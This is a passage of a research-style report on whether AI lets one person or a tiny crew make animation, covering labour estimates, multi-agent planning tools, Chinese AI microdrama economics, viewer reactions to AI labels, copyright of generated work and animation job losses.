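At h = 5%, a team of 200 can't shrink below ten people. To get down to one person, h has to be 0.5% or less and the rest of the work has to take almost no time. If Dupré's 175 hours per finished minute represents the studio's labour, 0.5% is about 52 minutes, in which one person would have to do all the writing, directing, choosing and fixing for that minute. Blendl's reported three hours is 1.7% of 175, so at his speed three or four people would replace the team of 200. At *Hell Grind*'s rate it would take 14 to 20 people, and at *Cat Biggie*'s rate, 91.

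Dupré's plan also gives a rough estimate of h. Of the 53 people, 48 work on layout, animation and compositing, which leaves about five, or 9%, for the storyboard and animatic. This doesn't count the writers, designers, director and sound staff. If models did everything after the animatic instantly and the storyboard artists worked at their present speed, a 200-person team would still need about 19 people. AI speeds up storyboards too, as the laptop advertisement shows, so the true share is probably lower, but the 9% would have to fall nearly twentyfold to reach 0.5%.

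The formula leaves out the work that AI creates, such as reviewing dozens of failed versions of each shot, which nobody in a conventional studio has to do. If each clip takes five minutes to review, reviewing takes between 5.5 and 28 hours per finished minute, depending on how many attempts each shot needs. That is 3% to 16% of Dupré's total, or 6 to 32 people out of 200. In a production that generates its shots with AI, reviewing could easily be the largest item in h. It is also the item most likely to fall quickly, since a model that got most shots right on the first attempt would remove nearly all of it.

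One person with a larger h can still finish something by taking longer or making something simpler. If a simpler product needs only a share s of the labour, and the maker takes t times as long as the studio would, the number of people needed is

200 × s × (h + (1 − h)/a) / t

If h is 5% and the rest of the work takes no time, the calculation gives exactly one person when the product needs a quarter of the labour and the schedule is two and a half times as long. Cutting dialogue, crowds and difficult camera moves could plausibly save three quarters of the work, and most of the solo makers made some of these cuts.

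A long schedule can make up for not having AI. Austin McConnell, a YouTuber, taught himself 3D animation and built his own production pipeline to make *Atlas: The Animated Movie*. Foley (2026), in *This YouTuber spent four years learning 3D animation*, puts the effort at four years, and Lang (2026), in *Austin McConnell On His Indie Feature*, reports that McConnell had a debilitating stroke during that time. If he worked full time and mostly alone, the 90-minute film took about 85 hours a minute. A season of twelve 22-minute episodes at that pace would take nearly twelve years. At the rate Higgsfield reports for *Hell Grind*, one person could make the season in about two years, but it would have the faults that reviewers found in *Hell Grind*.

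Mamleyeva told Screen Daily that the director of *Hell Grind* had spent a decade getting his first conventional feature made. Much of a decade like that is usually spent waiting for money, and a film-maker who needs little money can skip that wait. This can save small productions years, but it doesn't reduce the hours of work.

### What a person saves by working alone

A team of 200 has 19,900 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, while a team of ten has 45. Studios don't let everyone talk to everyone, so they employ supervisors and coordinators and write instructions down. A person working alone needs far less of this, so h is smaller for them than for a team.

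It is hard to establish how much smaller. If explaining and checking make up a fifth of the work left to people, removing them lowers the minimum in the table from ten to eight, which is useful but nowhere near enough. The directors interviewed for *AnimAgents* complained a lot about this work, and one thought that automatic updates between departments "would save many meetings". Independent animators often skip the storyboard, as Zilbalodis did on *Away*.

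Skipping planning may waste more time than it saves. Two of the four people in the field test were freelance 3D animators who usually rushed through planning. When AI made it easy to produce a storyboard and styleframes (sample images that set the visual style), they were glad to have them, and one used them directly in his production.

A lone maker also has to keep new work consistent with their own earlier decisions, and AI makes this harder by producing so much material. One of the twelve said that revising something from an early stage often meant redoing everything from scratch, because the new outputs didn't match. They most wanted help with planning and organising.

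*AnimAgents* is an attempt to provide this. One language-model agent acts as project manager, passing tasks to four others that handle ideas, scripts, design and pictures. Each stage has its own board, where the creator can trace earlier versions and revise one element without regenerating the rest. In a test, 16 professionals each planned one short film with the system and another with a single agent that used the same language and image models. They took 34.4 minutes on average with *AnimAgents*, about 13% less than the 39.6 minutes they took with the single agent. The researchers had set aside 40 minutes for the task, so the time limit may have hidden part of the difference.

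Because both versions used the same models, the 13% measures the value of better organisation rather than of AI. Corrections fell from 40% of participants' messages to 30%, and instructions about what to do next rose from 10% to 22%. Everyone preferred the system to their usual tools for coordinating stages, but they did not rate their creative control significantly higher than with the single agent. The researchers relied on participants' reports of their own sessions and had no outside experts judge the planned films, so it is unclear whether the faster sessions produced equally good plans.

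### One person with AI against two people without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes the best experiment on whether AI can stand in for a colleague, though in a very different business. Between May and July 2024, researchers randomly assigned staff at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day developing an idea for a real problem in their own business unit, and the best proposals went to the unit's leaders. A 2025 working paper analysed 776 participants, and the published version covers 791.

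Expert evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition had produced it. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations above people working alone without it. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 above that same baseline, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI beat about 64% of those who worked alone without it. So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague barely raised that person's score.

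AI also narrowed a gap in expertise. Without it, research staff proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. This finding applies best to animation, because a solo maker also has to work outside their specialism, as when an animator writes a script for the first time.

The rest of the Procter & Gamble findings apply mainly to the first weeks of a production, when a few people are working out a story or a pitch. The staff wrote proposals and didn't have to make the product, so a second person helped by contributing ideas and criticism. Most of the additional people on a production crew are there because each animator makes different shots at the same time. An experiment in which AI replaced one adviser doesn't show that it can replace 25 animators. Video models may be able to do that, but the evidence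 has to come from finished films.

The result on choosing ideas carries over better. AI improved the quality of people's ideas, but the researchers concluded that human judgement was still valuable for selecting among them. The study used GPT-4, and a current model might select better. Still, the film-makers describe the same division of labour, with models producing most of the options and people choosing between them.

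### When weak steps multiply

Hours measure how much work is left, but not how good the result is. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which the quality of a product is the quality of all its steps multiplied together. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 although nearly everything else on board worked. If a production has 20 steps and a crew does each at 95% of the best possible standard, the result reaches about 36% of that standard (0.95 to the 20th power).

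This explains why specialists are worth paying for, and also why AI helps a solo maker so much even where it is worse than a specialist. A person who does 15 of the steps at 95% and the other five at 60% gets a combined score of under 4% when the steps are multiplied together. If AI lifts the five weak steps to 85%, the score rises to about 21%, which is nearly six times as high and more than half the specialist crew's score. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits people like Frank Houbre, who could mix sound but had never animated.

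By the same arithmetic, the remaining human work matters more as AI improves the other steps. When every other step is at 95%, raising one step improves the total by 0.38 times the rise. When AI brings the others to 99%, the same rise improves the total by 0.83 times as much as the step itself. A good writer or actor therefore adds more to a film whose pictures are already excellent, which is one reason for London to hire a co-writer and actors while models made his images. This also helps explain the reviews of *DreadClub*, whose detailed backgrounds could not make up for mouths that moved badly and a plot that was hard to follow.

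Dropping steps saves hours and also raises quality. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that every step goes well is 60% with ten steps and 36% with twenty. CJ ENM wrote *Cat Biggie* without dialogue, which removed several steps that could have gone wrong.

A supervisor can send back a bad shot, though, whereas nobody could replace the rocket's seal after launch. Viewers also care about some parts of the work more than others. People watch *South Park* for the jokes, despite its crude animation. A solo maker who writes well can therefore choose a comedy in which crude movement does little harm. Someone whose only strength is beautiful images will have more trouble, because anyone can now get those from a model.

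## Whether small AI productions find viewers, income and legal protection

Tiny crews using AI have found a large audience in China for microdramas, serials that tell a story in dozens of very short episodes, mainly for phones. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) reports that Chinese makers released about 550,000 short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times as many as in all of 2025, and used AI to make more than 94% of them. At least 600 million people in China watch the AI-made ones.

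### Microdramas in China

The AI share of new titles is less certain than the total. *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026) gives 95% for the first quarter but only 64% for the second, when 86,000 new titles were supposedly live action. The 64% is probably wrong, because *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (乐, 吕 and 陈, 2026) puts new live-action titles at 1,934 a month early in the year and 1,629 in June, or roughly 5,000 a quarter.

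Many AI serials imitate live action, and others are 2D or 3D animation. According to 虎嗅's *仅仅半年，6亿人“中毒”AI短剧* (2026), live-action imitations grew from just over 10% of AI viewing in January to a peak of 60%. From July, platforms began steering viewers towards 3D animation. One creator said this was because stylised characters avoid the eerie look of almost-human faces and suit fantasy stories. By September, AI titles held 77 of the top 99 places on the most-watched list of Hongguo, ByteDance's microdrama app.

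Xinhua's *제작비 90% 줄었지만 적자 면한 작품 1.3%...中 AI 영상, '콘텐츠 본질'로 돌파구* (2026) reports that an ordinary microdrama takes 40 to 50 people about 30 days, while an AI one takes three to five people about ten. The work falls from at least 1,200 person-days to 50 or fewer. Most of the people an AI production doesn't need are actors and film crew, so the comparison is weak evidence about animators.

The same article compares *Hou Xiyouji*, an AI-generated sequel to *Journey to the West*, with other animation. The series cost about 27 million yuan ($4 million), or roughly 20,000 yuan a minute, while television animation of similar quality supposedly costs 500,000 yuan a minute. The higher figure is about $75,000, more than four times the French average, so the real saving is probably nearer fivefold than 25-fold. The series began airing in prime time on Hunan Television in August, and Fast Company China's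 *AI 漫剧，造得出爆款，造得出好生意吗？* (2026) reports that it came first in the ratings. A broadcaster's audience will therefore accept some AI-generated series, though a large media company made this one.

Very few microdramas are nearly as successful. Huang Qiang of the technology company Kunlun Tech counts about 2,450 hits (0.5%) among the 490,000 titles released by the end of September, according to People's Daily Online's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026).

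### What the makers earn

Platforms typically pay by the view, and the rate has fallen sharply. Yicai Global's *Making Money From AI Comic Dramas Gets Harder as Platform Payouts Shrink* (2026) reports that 10,000 views earned 30 to 100 yuan in the second half of 2025 and now earn 5 to 10 yuan. The computing cost of an episode rose from 17 yuan to between 80 and 100 yuan. A polished serial costs 800 to 1,500 yuan a minute, so 100 minutes cost about 100,000 yuan ($15,000).

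The research firm DataEye treats 50 million views as the break-even point, and only 1.3% of the 221,900 AI titles released in the first half of 2026 reached it. Xinhua reports that the other 98.7% lose money, but DataEye inferred this from views and did not examine anyone's accounts. At 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 views, 50 million views bring in 25,000 to 50,000 yuan. That would not cover a 100,000-yuan serial, but a serial made at home for 3,000 yuan would need only three to six million views to break even. 乐 and colleagues report that 5.8% of the titles passed ten million views. If cheap serials draw as many views as the rest, at least one in 17 might recover its computing bill, which doesn't include any pay for the maker.

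The table gives six cases. Yicai's *轻松回本的AI漫剧千里挑一，这个行业正处于出清的前夜* (2026), the longer Chinese original of Yicai Global's article, has the most useful figures on people working alone.

| Serial | People | Length | Cost | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xingyu's palace comedy | 1 | 12 episodes, 20 minutes | 1,715 yuan | 49,509 views and 19.64 yuan in its first month | Yicai |
| Lin Wei's first serial | 1 | 60 episodes | 2,000 to 3,000 yuan for computing | about 16,000 yuan | Yicai |
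| *Through the Shan Hai Jing* | 1 | three-minute episodes | just over 10,000 yuan | a million followers in two weeks | 闫 |
| *Guixu* | 1 | 12 episodes, about 96 minutes | about 200,000 yuan | 100 million views | Xinhua |
| *Wan Yao Tu Lu Zhuan* | 3 | 12 seasons | not published | estimated profit of 6 to 20 million yuan | 虎嗅 |
| *Armed into the Song Dynasty* | 6 | 1,000 episodes of under two minutes | not published | 4 billion views | Xinhua |

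*Guixu* comes closest to a solo television season. Its maker had no formal film training and produced 12 science-fiction episodes of about eight minutes each. At today's rates, 100 million views would earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, less than the serial cost to make. The maker may have had a better contract or earned more before rates fell. Even so, a solo maker can draw a huge audience and earn little from it.

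Xingyu, whose serial earned less than 20 yuan in its first month, would have needed about 4.3 million views to break even. Lin Wei, a former travel blogger, cleared roughly 13,000 yuan for two and a half months of work, or about $780 a month. She generates video at low resolution and enlarges it, which cuts the credits needed for 30 seconds of video from 3,300 to 600. She can do this because her viewers watch on phones. A Yan, the creator of *Through the Shan Hai Jing*, says he earns several times his office salary. His money comes largely from advertisers and an exclusive deal with Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. He also kept his office job, on flexible terms.

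The six people behind *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, including a former ride-hailing driver, release up to 100 episodes a week. If each works 40 hours a week, they spend a little over one hour on each finished minute, well under half of what Hugo Blendl reports for *Zero to Hero*. Viewers evidently accept episodes made at this speed.

A company can't simply keep the savings, because its competitors have the same tools. The head of one production company told Yicai that one person now makes three serials a month, while ten people used to make one. Output per person has risen thirtyfold, but profits have barely moved, since computing now takes half the budget instead of 20% to 30%. In Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026), an executive at Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, says the studio wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone.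 A project director there says it needs the speed to stay profitable while prices keep falling.

Xinhua reports that marketing can take more than 80% of revenue, and small makers usually can't afford any. Lin Wei thinks they shouldn't try, because a hit will spread anyway and advertising can't rescue a failure. 虎嗅 reports that current hits often come from small workshops, but one producer in the article advises people to stay out unless they can afford ten failures. If each title independently had a 1.3% chance of reaching DataEye's threshold, ten attempts would give about a 12% chance of reaching it at least once.

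### Microdramas for viewers abroad

Companies selling AI microdramas outside China charge subscriptions more often than they rely on advertising, so they need viewers who will pay. TheWrap's *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real — and Thriving Under Our Noses* (2026) describes the Indian company Dashverse, which released about 100 AI series in June 2026 and planned to release 1,000 a month by the end of the year. An hour of a series costs Dashverse $20,000 to $30,000 to make, compared with $150,000 for live action. Dashverse's cost works out to about $330 to $500 a minute, close to invideo's price for an AI-generated film.

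Dashverse employs 700 people across its business. StoReel, a Chinese company that also sells abroad, has 60 people making its AI content, including 20 on scripts and 20 on production. Both spend between ten days and a month on a script, then a month producing the series. Both have paying subscribers, and neither has reduced making a series to one person writing prompts, although their staff work on many series at once.

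Dashverse says its subscription app retains 68% of viewers on AI content. The head of Holywater, a Ukrainian company, says AI series with human-looking characters hold viewers about as well as live action. Neither company has published the data behind its claim. But Holywater sells both AI and live-action series, so it would lose subscribers if it moved to AI and viewers disliked the result.

The wider microdrama market in the United States grew from 26 million monthly viewers in 2024 to 66 million in 2025, according to Chmielewski, Ross and colleagues. CandyJar, which releases about one romance a week, expects more than $100 million in annual sales. Its series typically cost $100,000 to $300,000 each. Its parent company, Inkitt, has set up a separate platform for AI-generated series and predicts that AI will cut production costs by 99%.

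Roettgers's *For better or worse, AI microdramas are here* describes continuity errors in *Bound by Fire*, a cheap series from the Israeli company Shortical. The hero's clothes change as he moves from one room to the next. His eight-year-old daughter is almost as tall as her mother in one shot and a head shorter in the next, and a dress keeps changing its pattern. A studio's continuity staff would catch all of these. Shortical still raised $100 million, partly because of the show, so investors, at least, didn't think such errors would drive viewers away.

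In *We Made an 'Off Campus' Microdrama for $150 Using AI*, Patton (2026) tried StoReel's tool for the public. TheWrap made four one-minute episodes parodying a hockey romance in four days, using about $150 of credits. Assuming eight-hour days, each finished minute took eight hours for an entertainment reporter using a new tool. Patton concluded that anyone can now make a microdrama, but that this doesn't mean anyone should watch it.

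A few low-budget serials have made a lot of money. *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad. What comes next?* (Huang, 2026) cites a newspaper report that *The Persian Revenge* cost 3,000 yuan to make and took in more than $500,000 in 72 hours. The $500,000 is revenue before deducting the platform's share and any advertising costs, and newspapers report such cases because they are rare. Naavik's *What Game Studios Can Learn from the AI Microdrama Boom* mentions estimates that 90% of microdrama apps lose money.

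### Do viewers mark down AI work?

Hostile comments about *Twins Hinahima* and *Legenda Bertuah* suggest that an AI label puts people off, but experimental evidence is less clear. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two stories of about 200 words, which was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or presented with no author named. The label had no reliable effect on how much they enjoyed the story, whether they would recommend it, or how creative or original they found it, and the differences were all small. But with about 85 people per label, the study could only reliably detect differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest negative effect.

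Participants who thought more effort had gone into a story enjoyed it more, even when it was labelled as AI-written. Those who already liked AI were also more willing to recommend the AI-labelled stories. If the same is true of animation, viewers might enjoy a solo maker's episode more if they are shown the work behind it, and less if the maker boasts of finishing it in four hours.

Labels seem to damage trust in the maker more than interest in the work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was required. In another study it covers, AI labels on social media did not significantly change how much people said they would engage with a post. The stated reason for using AI can also matter. In Li and Lu's research on generated news images, people responded better when the publisher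 said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than to save money, so TRANS7 may have been wise to deny that *Legenda Bertuah* was about cost.

Hiding the use of AI is risky too. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tended to think that humans had made the pictures they liked, whether or not that was true. The paper also cites evidence that people lower their ratings if they learn that AI made a work after they have formed a first impression of it. A film-maker who lets viewers assume that a person drew everything could therefore do worse than one who labels the work from the start. No one in the study bought anything, and none of these experiments used a cartoon or a series.

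Viewing figures suggest that people who dislike AI often stop minding it when a story holds their attention. One viewer told 虎嗅 that she used to find the fake people in AI dramas unwatchable, but now stays up late for the shows. But most Chinese microdramas are free and the platforms choose what to recommend, so those 600 million viewers are mainly evidence that people tolerate AI when it is free and recommended to them.

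Selling cinema tickets is harder. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, billed as China's first AI feature in cinemas, took only 1.8 million yuan (about $270,000) in its first three weeks, according to Xinhua. The tepid reviews of *Hell Grind* suggest one reason is that faults people overlook for two minutes become tiresome over 90 minutes.

Polish matters less than AI companies tend to assume. May (2026), in *Is animation having a punk rock moment?*, reports that audiences were queuing for a "shonkily made" cartoon about a cow, and takes this as a sign of how people feel about AI. The queues at least suggest that audiences will forgive crude pictures, as *South Park* viewers have for decades. They are weaker evidence that audiences reject AI, since people may simply have liked the cartoon. AI images may therefore not be what a solo maker needs to find viewers.

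Established artists face a different risk. The Ankler reports that Jorge R. Gutierrez withdrew from Amazon's AI programme after a backlash on social media, two days after the company announced his series, *Punky Duck*. Amazon lost the series because of the AI label, before anybody had seen any of it. An unknown person making a serial at home has much less reputation to lose.

### What platforms allow

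Solo makers depend on platforms to reach viewers, and platforms have started to limit mass-produced video. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule the "inauthentic content" rule. The rule bars mass-produced or repetitive videos from earning advertising money, but it doesn't ban AI. A weekly series with new stories should still be able to earn money, while a channel that repeats the same nursery rhyme with different animals may not.

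New makers also have to meet YouTube's subscriber and viewing-time requirements before it pays them. Huang reports that the team behind *Ma: The Word We're Born With*, an AI drama that went viral and won awards, could not qualify at first. Other people can copy and clip such a film while its makers wait to qualify.

Labelling rules are lighter. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI-generated content, eight of which, including YouTube and TikTok, also give creators a way to label it. On most YouTube videos the label appears only in the expanded description, where few viewers are likely to see it. When YouTube introduced its disclosure rule in 2024, it exempted clearly unrealistic content, including animation.

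Chinese rules put more of a burden on the maker. Measures that took effect on 1 September 2026 set up a tiered system of filing, review and release for microdramas, 闫 reports. Makers need explicit consent to use a person's face or voice and must keep traceable records. In November the broadcasting regulator began a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic titles. Unlike a large company, a solo maker has no staff to handle the filing and record-keeping and must do it between episodes.

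### Who owns an AI-made cartoon

The Academy ruled out *Gods Don't Give Gifts* under a definition that depends on who created the movement, and American copyright similarly depends on who created the work. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, a prompt alone doesn't give a person enough control to be the author of what the model produces. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, and a prompt usually supplies only the idea.

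Writing more prompts doesn't give the user authorship of the output. The US Copyright Office compared it to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. Chinese film-makers called it "drawing cards". By the Office's reasoning, the *Hell Grind* crew did not gain authorship of a shot by generating it 64 times.

People own what they contribute if it is still visible in the result. An artist who draws a character and has a model colour it keeps the rights to the drawing that shows through. Creative changes to a generated image can also qualify, as can a creative selection and arrangement of generated material. In 2023 the Office applied this to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Its author, Kristina Kashtanova, had rights in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the words and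 pictures, but not in the individual pictures. According to the 2025 report, a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds can still have copyright as a whole.

A solo maker who writes a script, generates every clip from text and edits them probably owns the script and the edit, but not the individual clips. A stranger could copy a single clip, or perhaps put the heroine's generated face in another serial. Contanimation has a stronger claim to *La triste figura* because an artist drew the storyboard, and the makers of *Critterz* have a stronger claim because their artists draw the characters first. The animators on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* could probably claim the movement too, since their rough animation determined it. Methods that take more labour generally give better protection.

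American courts have ruled that software cannot be the sole author of a copyrighted work, but they have not yet settled how much a human must contribute. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture with his software as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Jason Allen's dispute with the Copyright Office is about how much a human must contribute. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make a Midjourney picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register it in 2023 because he would not disclaim the generated parts, and he sued in 2024.

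Japan gives more weight to prompting. Under 2024 guidance from its Agency for Cultural Affairs, authorship is decided case by case, but detailed instructions can count towards it, and so can repeated attempts if the person revises the instructions after seeing each result. In November 2025 police in Chiba referred a man to prosecutors for copying a picture that another man had generated, reportedly with more than 20,000 prompts. The referral reflects only the police's view, and a court might disagree.

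Chinese courts have gone further than American ones in protecting AI-generated images. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man held the copyright in a picture of a woman he had generated with Stable Diffusion, because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices. It awarded him 500 yuan. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over generated pictures of a chair because it found too little original human input. A solo maker in China therefore has good reason to keep every prompt and draft. The same clip could be protected by copyright in China but not in the United States, which makes it harder to sell an AI serial abroad.

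Copyright matters most to people who want to keep earning from the same characters. The Chinese company Buming Culture made six seasons of one AI romance, opened social-media accounts for its two artificial leads, sold copies of their jewellery and held a fan event. Income from the characters depends on nobody else selling their likenesses. Weak copyright does less harm to a serial that earns most of its money within three months.

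Even clear copyright ownership wouldn't stop imitators, because copyright doesn't protect a plot outline. 乐 and colleagues found several versions of each popular AI serial, made by different companies with new names and altered subplots. A single maker is unlikely to outproduce those companies. Fast Company China lists unsettled ownership among the problems that limit income.

Some solo makers avoid part of this problem by adapting stories that belong to someone else. Yuewen, which publishes online novels, has signed more than 5,000 individuals and one-person studios. Yicai reports that Yuewen's ten highest-earning creators each make over a million yuan ($150,000) a year. That is a good income, but the figure covers only ten people, and Yuewen keeps the underlying stories.

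### Characters that belong to studios

Hollywood studios are suing the companies behind the models. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it that September. The three studios then jointly sued MiniMax, the Chinese company whose newer H3 model did well in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. The studios argue that the companies copied their films and characters to train the models, and that users can now generate recognisable versions of those characters. Midjourney argues that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In February 2026 Disney also sent ByteDance a legal demand over Seedance 2.0, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

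The studios have brought these cases against the companies, but the outcome could also hurt solo makers. A court could force a company to withdraw or restrict a model while a maker is halfway through a season, leaving the maker in the same position as the *Critterz* team when Sora closed. Most makers in the earlier sections used Seedance, Kling or another commercial model, and few could switch models without changing how their characters look.

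A maker can also infringe by accident, since American law doesn't require intent. According to Warner's complaint, a request for a classic comic-book superhero battle produced Warner's heroes without naming any of them. Someone who asks for a friendly blue alien may get one that a studio already owns and not recognise it. Studios have artists and lawyers to check for this. Roettgers notes that the dragons in *Bound by Fire* look just like those of a popular television franchise. Shortical's head of content told TheWrap that his company could cast "somebody who looks like Brad Pitt", but the company later clarified that it would not license AI content using an actor's likeness without permission.

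In September 2026 an AI animation credited to Antrofrog went viral on X, and viewers objected that its character looked familiar (Fear, 2026, *Viral AI animation sparks controversy over familiar character design*). Viewers notice a resemblance quickly, but this helps an unknown maker only if it happens before release. Drawing the character by hand before using a video model can help the maker catch a resemblance early and support a claim to ownership, because the maker then knows where the design came from and has drawings to prove it.

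## What has happened to jobs in animation

Few people earn a living from AI animation they make alone, but studios can use the same tools to employ fewer artists. The best-known forecast is CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), which the Animation Guild, Hollywood's union for animation workers, commissioned with three other artists' groups. It projected that generative AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate about 118,500 of the 555,000 American film, television and animation jobs (21.4%) by 2026. The industry has since lost jobs on roughly that scale, but about half of the loss came before video models could make a usable shot.

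### How CVL reached its figure

In November and December 2023, the consulting firm CVL surveyed 300 managers in six entertainment industries. Half of the managers worked in film, television, animation or broadcasting. CVL asked whether AI would merge or replace job titles in their division over the next three years, and what share of jobs this would affect. It turned the answers into a score for each industry and combined it with official data on employment and skills. The 21.4% estimate therefore mostly reflects what managers expected in late 2023.

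CVL warned that "disrupted" jobs are not necessarily lost. Its estimate leaves out freelancers, who would raise the number, and any new jobs AI creates, which would offset some of the losses.

Some of the managers' answers are hard to believe. Three quarters said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. But only 25% of the businesses had an AI programme in place, and another 47% were planning one or just starting. Even if all of those businesses had cut jobs, they would make up 72% of the total, which is less than three quarters.

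The managers also seem to have misjudged which jobs were most at risk. About a third expected losses among sound editors and 3D modellers, but only 15% expected them among animators and storyboard artists. In productions that generate all their images, AI has replaced the animators, while sound staff have mostly kept their jobs.

### What the employment figures show

The official monthly jobs series closest to animation covers film and sound recording, including cinemas but not broadcasters. FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* gives 426,900 jobs in May 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* gives a preliminary 328,400 for October 2026, 23% fewer.

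That is close to CVL's 21.4%, but the timing only partly fits AI as the cause. The yearly figures in FRED's *Full-time and part-time employees* fell from 444,000 in 2022 to 381,000 in 2023, when writers and actors were on strike, and barely changed in 2024. If the series are comparable, the industry has since lost about another 50,000 jobs, and AI could have contributed to that second fall.

Two other Bureau figures are easy to misread. Unemployment among people who last worked in the industry jumped from 10.7% in September 2026 to 19.3% in October, yet employers reported 3,200 more jobs over the same month. The unemployment rate comes from a household survey that includes few people from any small industry, so the jump may be mostly noise. Output per hour rose 21% in 2023, more likely because studios and cinemas kept selling finished films while the strikes stopped people from making new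 ones than because of automation.

The Bureau also counts special effects artists and animators as one occupation, and many of them work on games. WageDex's *Special Effects Artists and Animators Salary* compiles the yearly counts, which leave out the self-employed.

| May | Employees in the US | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29,340 | |
| 2020 | 26,460 | −10% |
| 2021 | 20,430 | −23% |
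| 2022 | 35,990 | +76% |
| 2023 | 29,940 | −17% |
| 2024 | 21,280 | −29% |
| 2025 | 19,970 | −6% |

The rise in 2022 is too large to come from hiring alone, so that year is a poor starting point. From 2015 to 2019 the job count stayed between 28,560 and 30,240, and the latest figure is about a third below that range. Most of the fall since 2023 happened by May 2024, two months before the release of *DreadClub*, whose characters moved little except their lips. In the year after May 2024, while video models improved quickly, the count fell only 6%.

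Some concept and background artists may already have lost work to image models by 2024. The May 2025 count is too early to show any effect of 2026's models.

The number of special effects artists and animators employed in Los Angeles fell 55% in two years, from 10,340 in May 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*) to 4,650 in May 2025 (WageDex, *Special Effects Artists and Animators in Los Angeles-Long Beach-Anaheim*). In the rest of the country, it fell about 22%. Artists in Atlanta and Seattle could use the same AI models, so the gap suggests that something specific to Hollywood caused much of the loss there. Hollywood studios might have adopted AI faster, but probably not by enough to explain so large a difference by 2025.

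The effect of AI may appear sooner among freelancers, whom the employer survey does not count, because clients can stop hiring them without announcing anything. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* counts 51,900 jobs in 2025, including the self-employed, who hold 63% of them. The equivalent total for 2024 was 57,100. Subtracting employees from both totals suggests that self-employment fell by about 11% in a year, compared with 6% for employees. This comparison is rough because it combines two kinds of estimate.

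The Bureau has also lowered its projection for the occupation, from 1.6% growth over ten years to a loss of 100 jobs by 2035. It expects games, films and television to support demand, but says that AI "may dampen" demand by speeding up some tasks.

CVL expected entry-level jobs to go first. Large entry-level losses should have quickly raised the pay of the lowest-paid tenth, because many of the lowest-paid jobs would have dropped out of the count. That pay rose 2.6% between May 2023 and May 2025, slightly less than median pay. The cuts therefore seem to have reached people at every level, although the loss of well-paid Los Angeles jobs could hide some of the effect of entry-level losses.

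### Commissions, work abroad and mergers

Studios had other reasons to employ fewer animators. CVL reports that new American film and television commissions fell below their pandemic shutdown level in 2023, because production stopped for much of the year. Traditional television was also shrinking, and media companies hadn't found a reliable replacement for the lost revenue.

TheWrap's *Animation Anger*, published before the Guild's 2024 contract talks, reports that AI was a major issue for members but that they also complained about low wages, burnout and outsourcing. Studios were outsourcing long before generative AI, for example by having *The Simpsons* drawn in Korea, and this would also help to explain why Los Angeles lost so many jobs.

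The latest cuts come from companies under financial pressure. *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs* (Lang, 2026) reports that Skydance wants to save $6 billion a year after a merger that left it with nearly $87 billion of debt. Disney has reportedly asked managers to cut annual costs by 20%, according to *Disney's Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming* (Lang, 2026). *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid 'Long And Lean' Production Shift* (Lang, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which Pixar was reportedly among the hardest-hit divisions.

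Debt and mergers would have eliminated jobs even without AI, but they also make AI more attractive. A manager who has to cut costs by 20% will look harder at a tool that might allow smaller crews. Nobody can then say exactly how many jobs were lost to each cause.

Netflix's layoffs are harder to explain by financial trouble. In the letter announcing that 6% of staff would go, its chief executives wrote that "our business is strong and growing", quoted in Lang's *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs* (2026). Months earlier, according to Cartoon Brew's *Artificial Intelligence Archives*, Netflix had been recruiting for INKubator, an animation studio built around generative AI. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that INKubator replaced the people who lost their jobs.

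Companies are much more willing to credit AI for a small crew when they are promoting a film. James Richardson publicly claimed that 15 people using AI could do the work of 200 or 300 on *Critterz*, and CJ ENM also described AI as a substitute for a larger crew on *Cat Biggie*. Both were talking about new productions, though, and neither identified anyone who lost a job.

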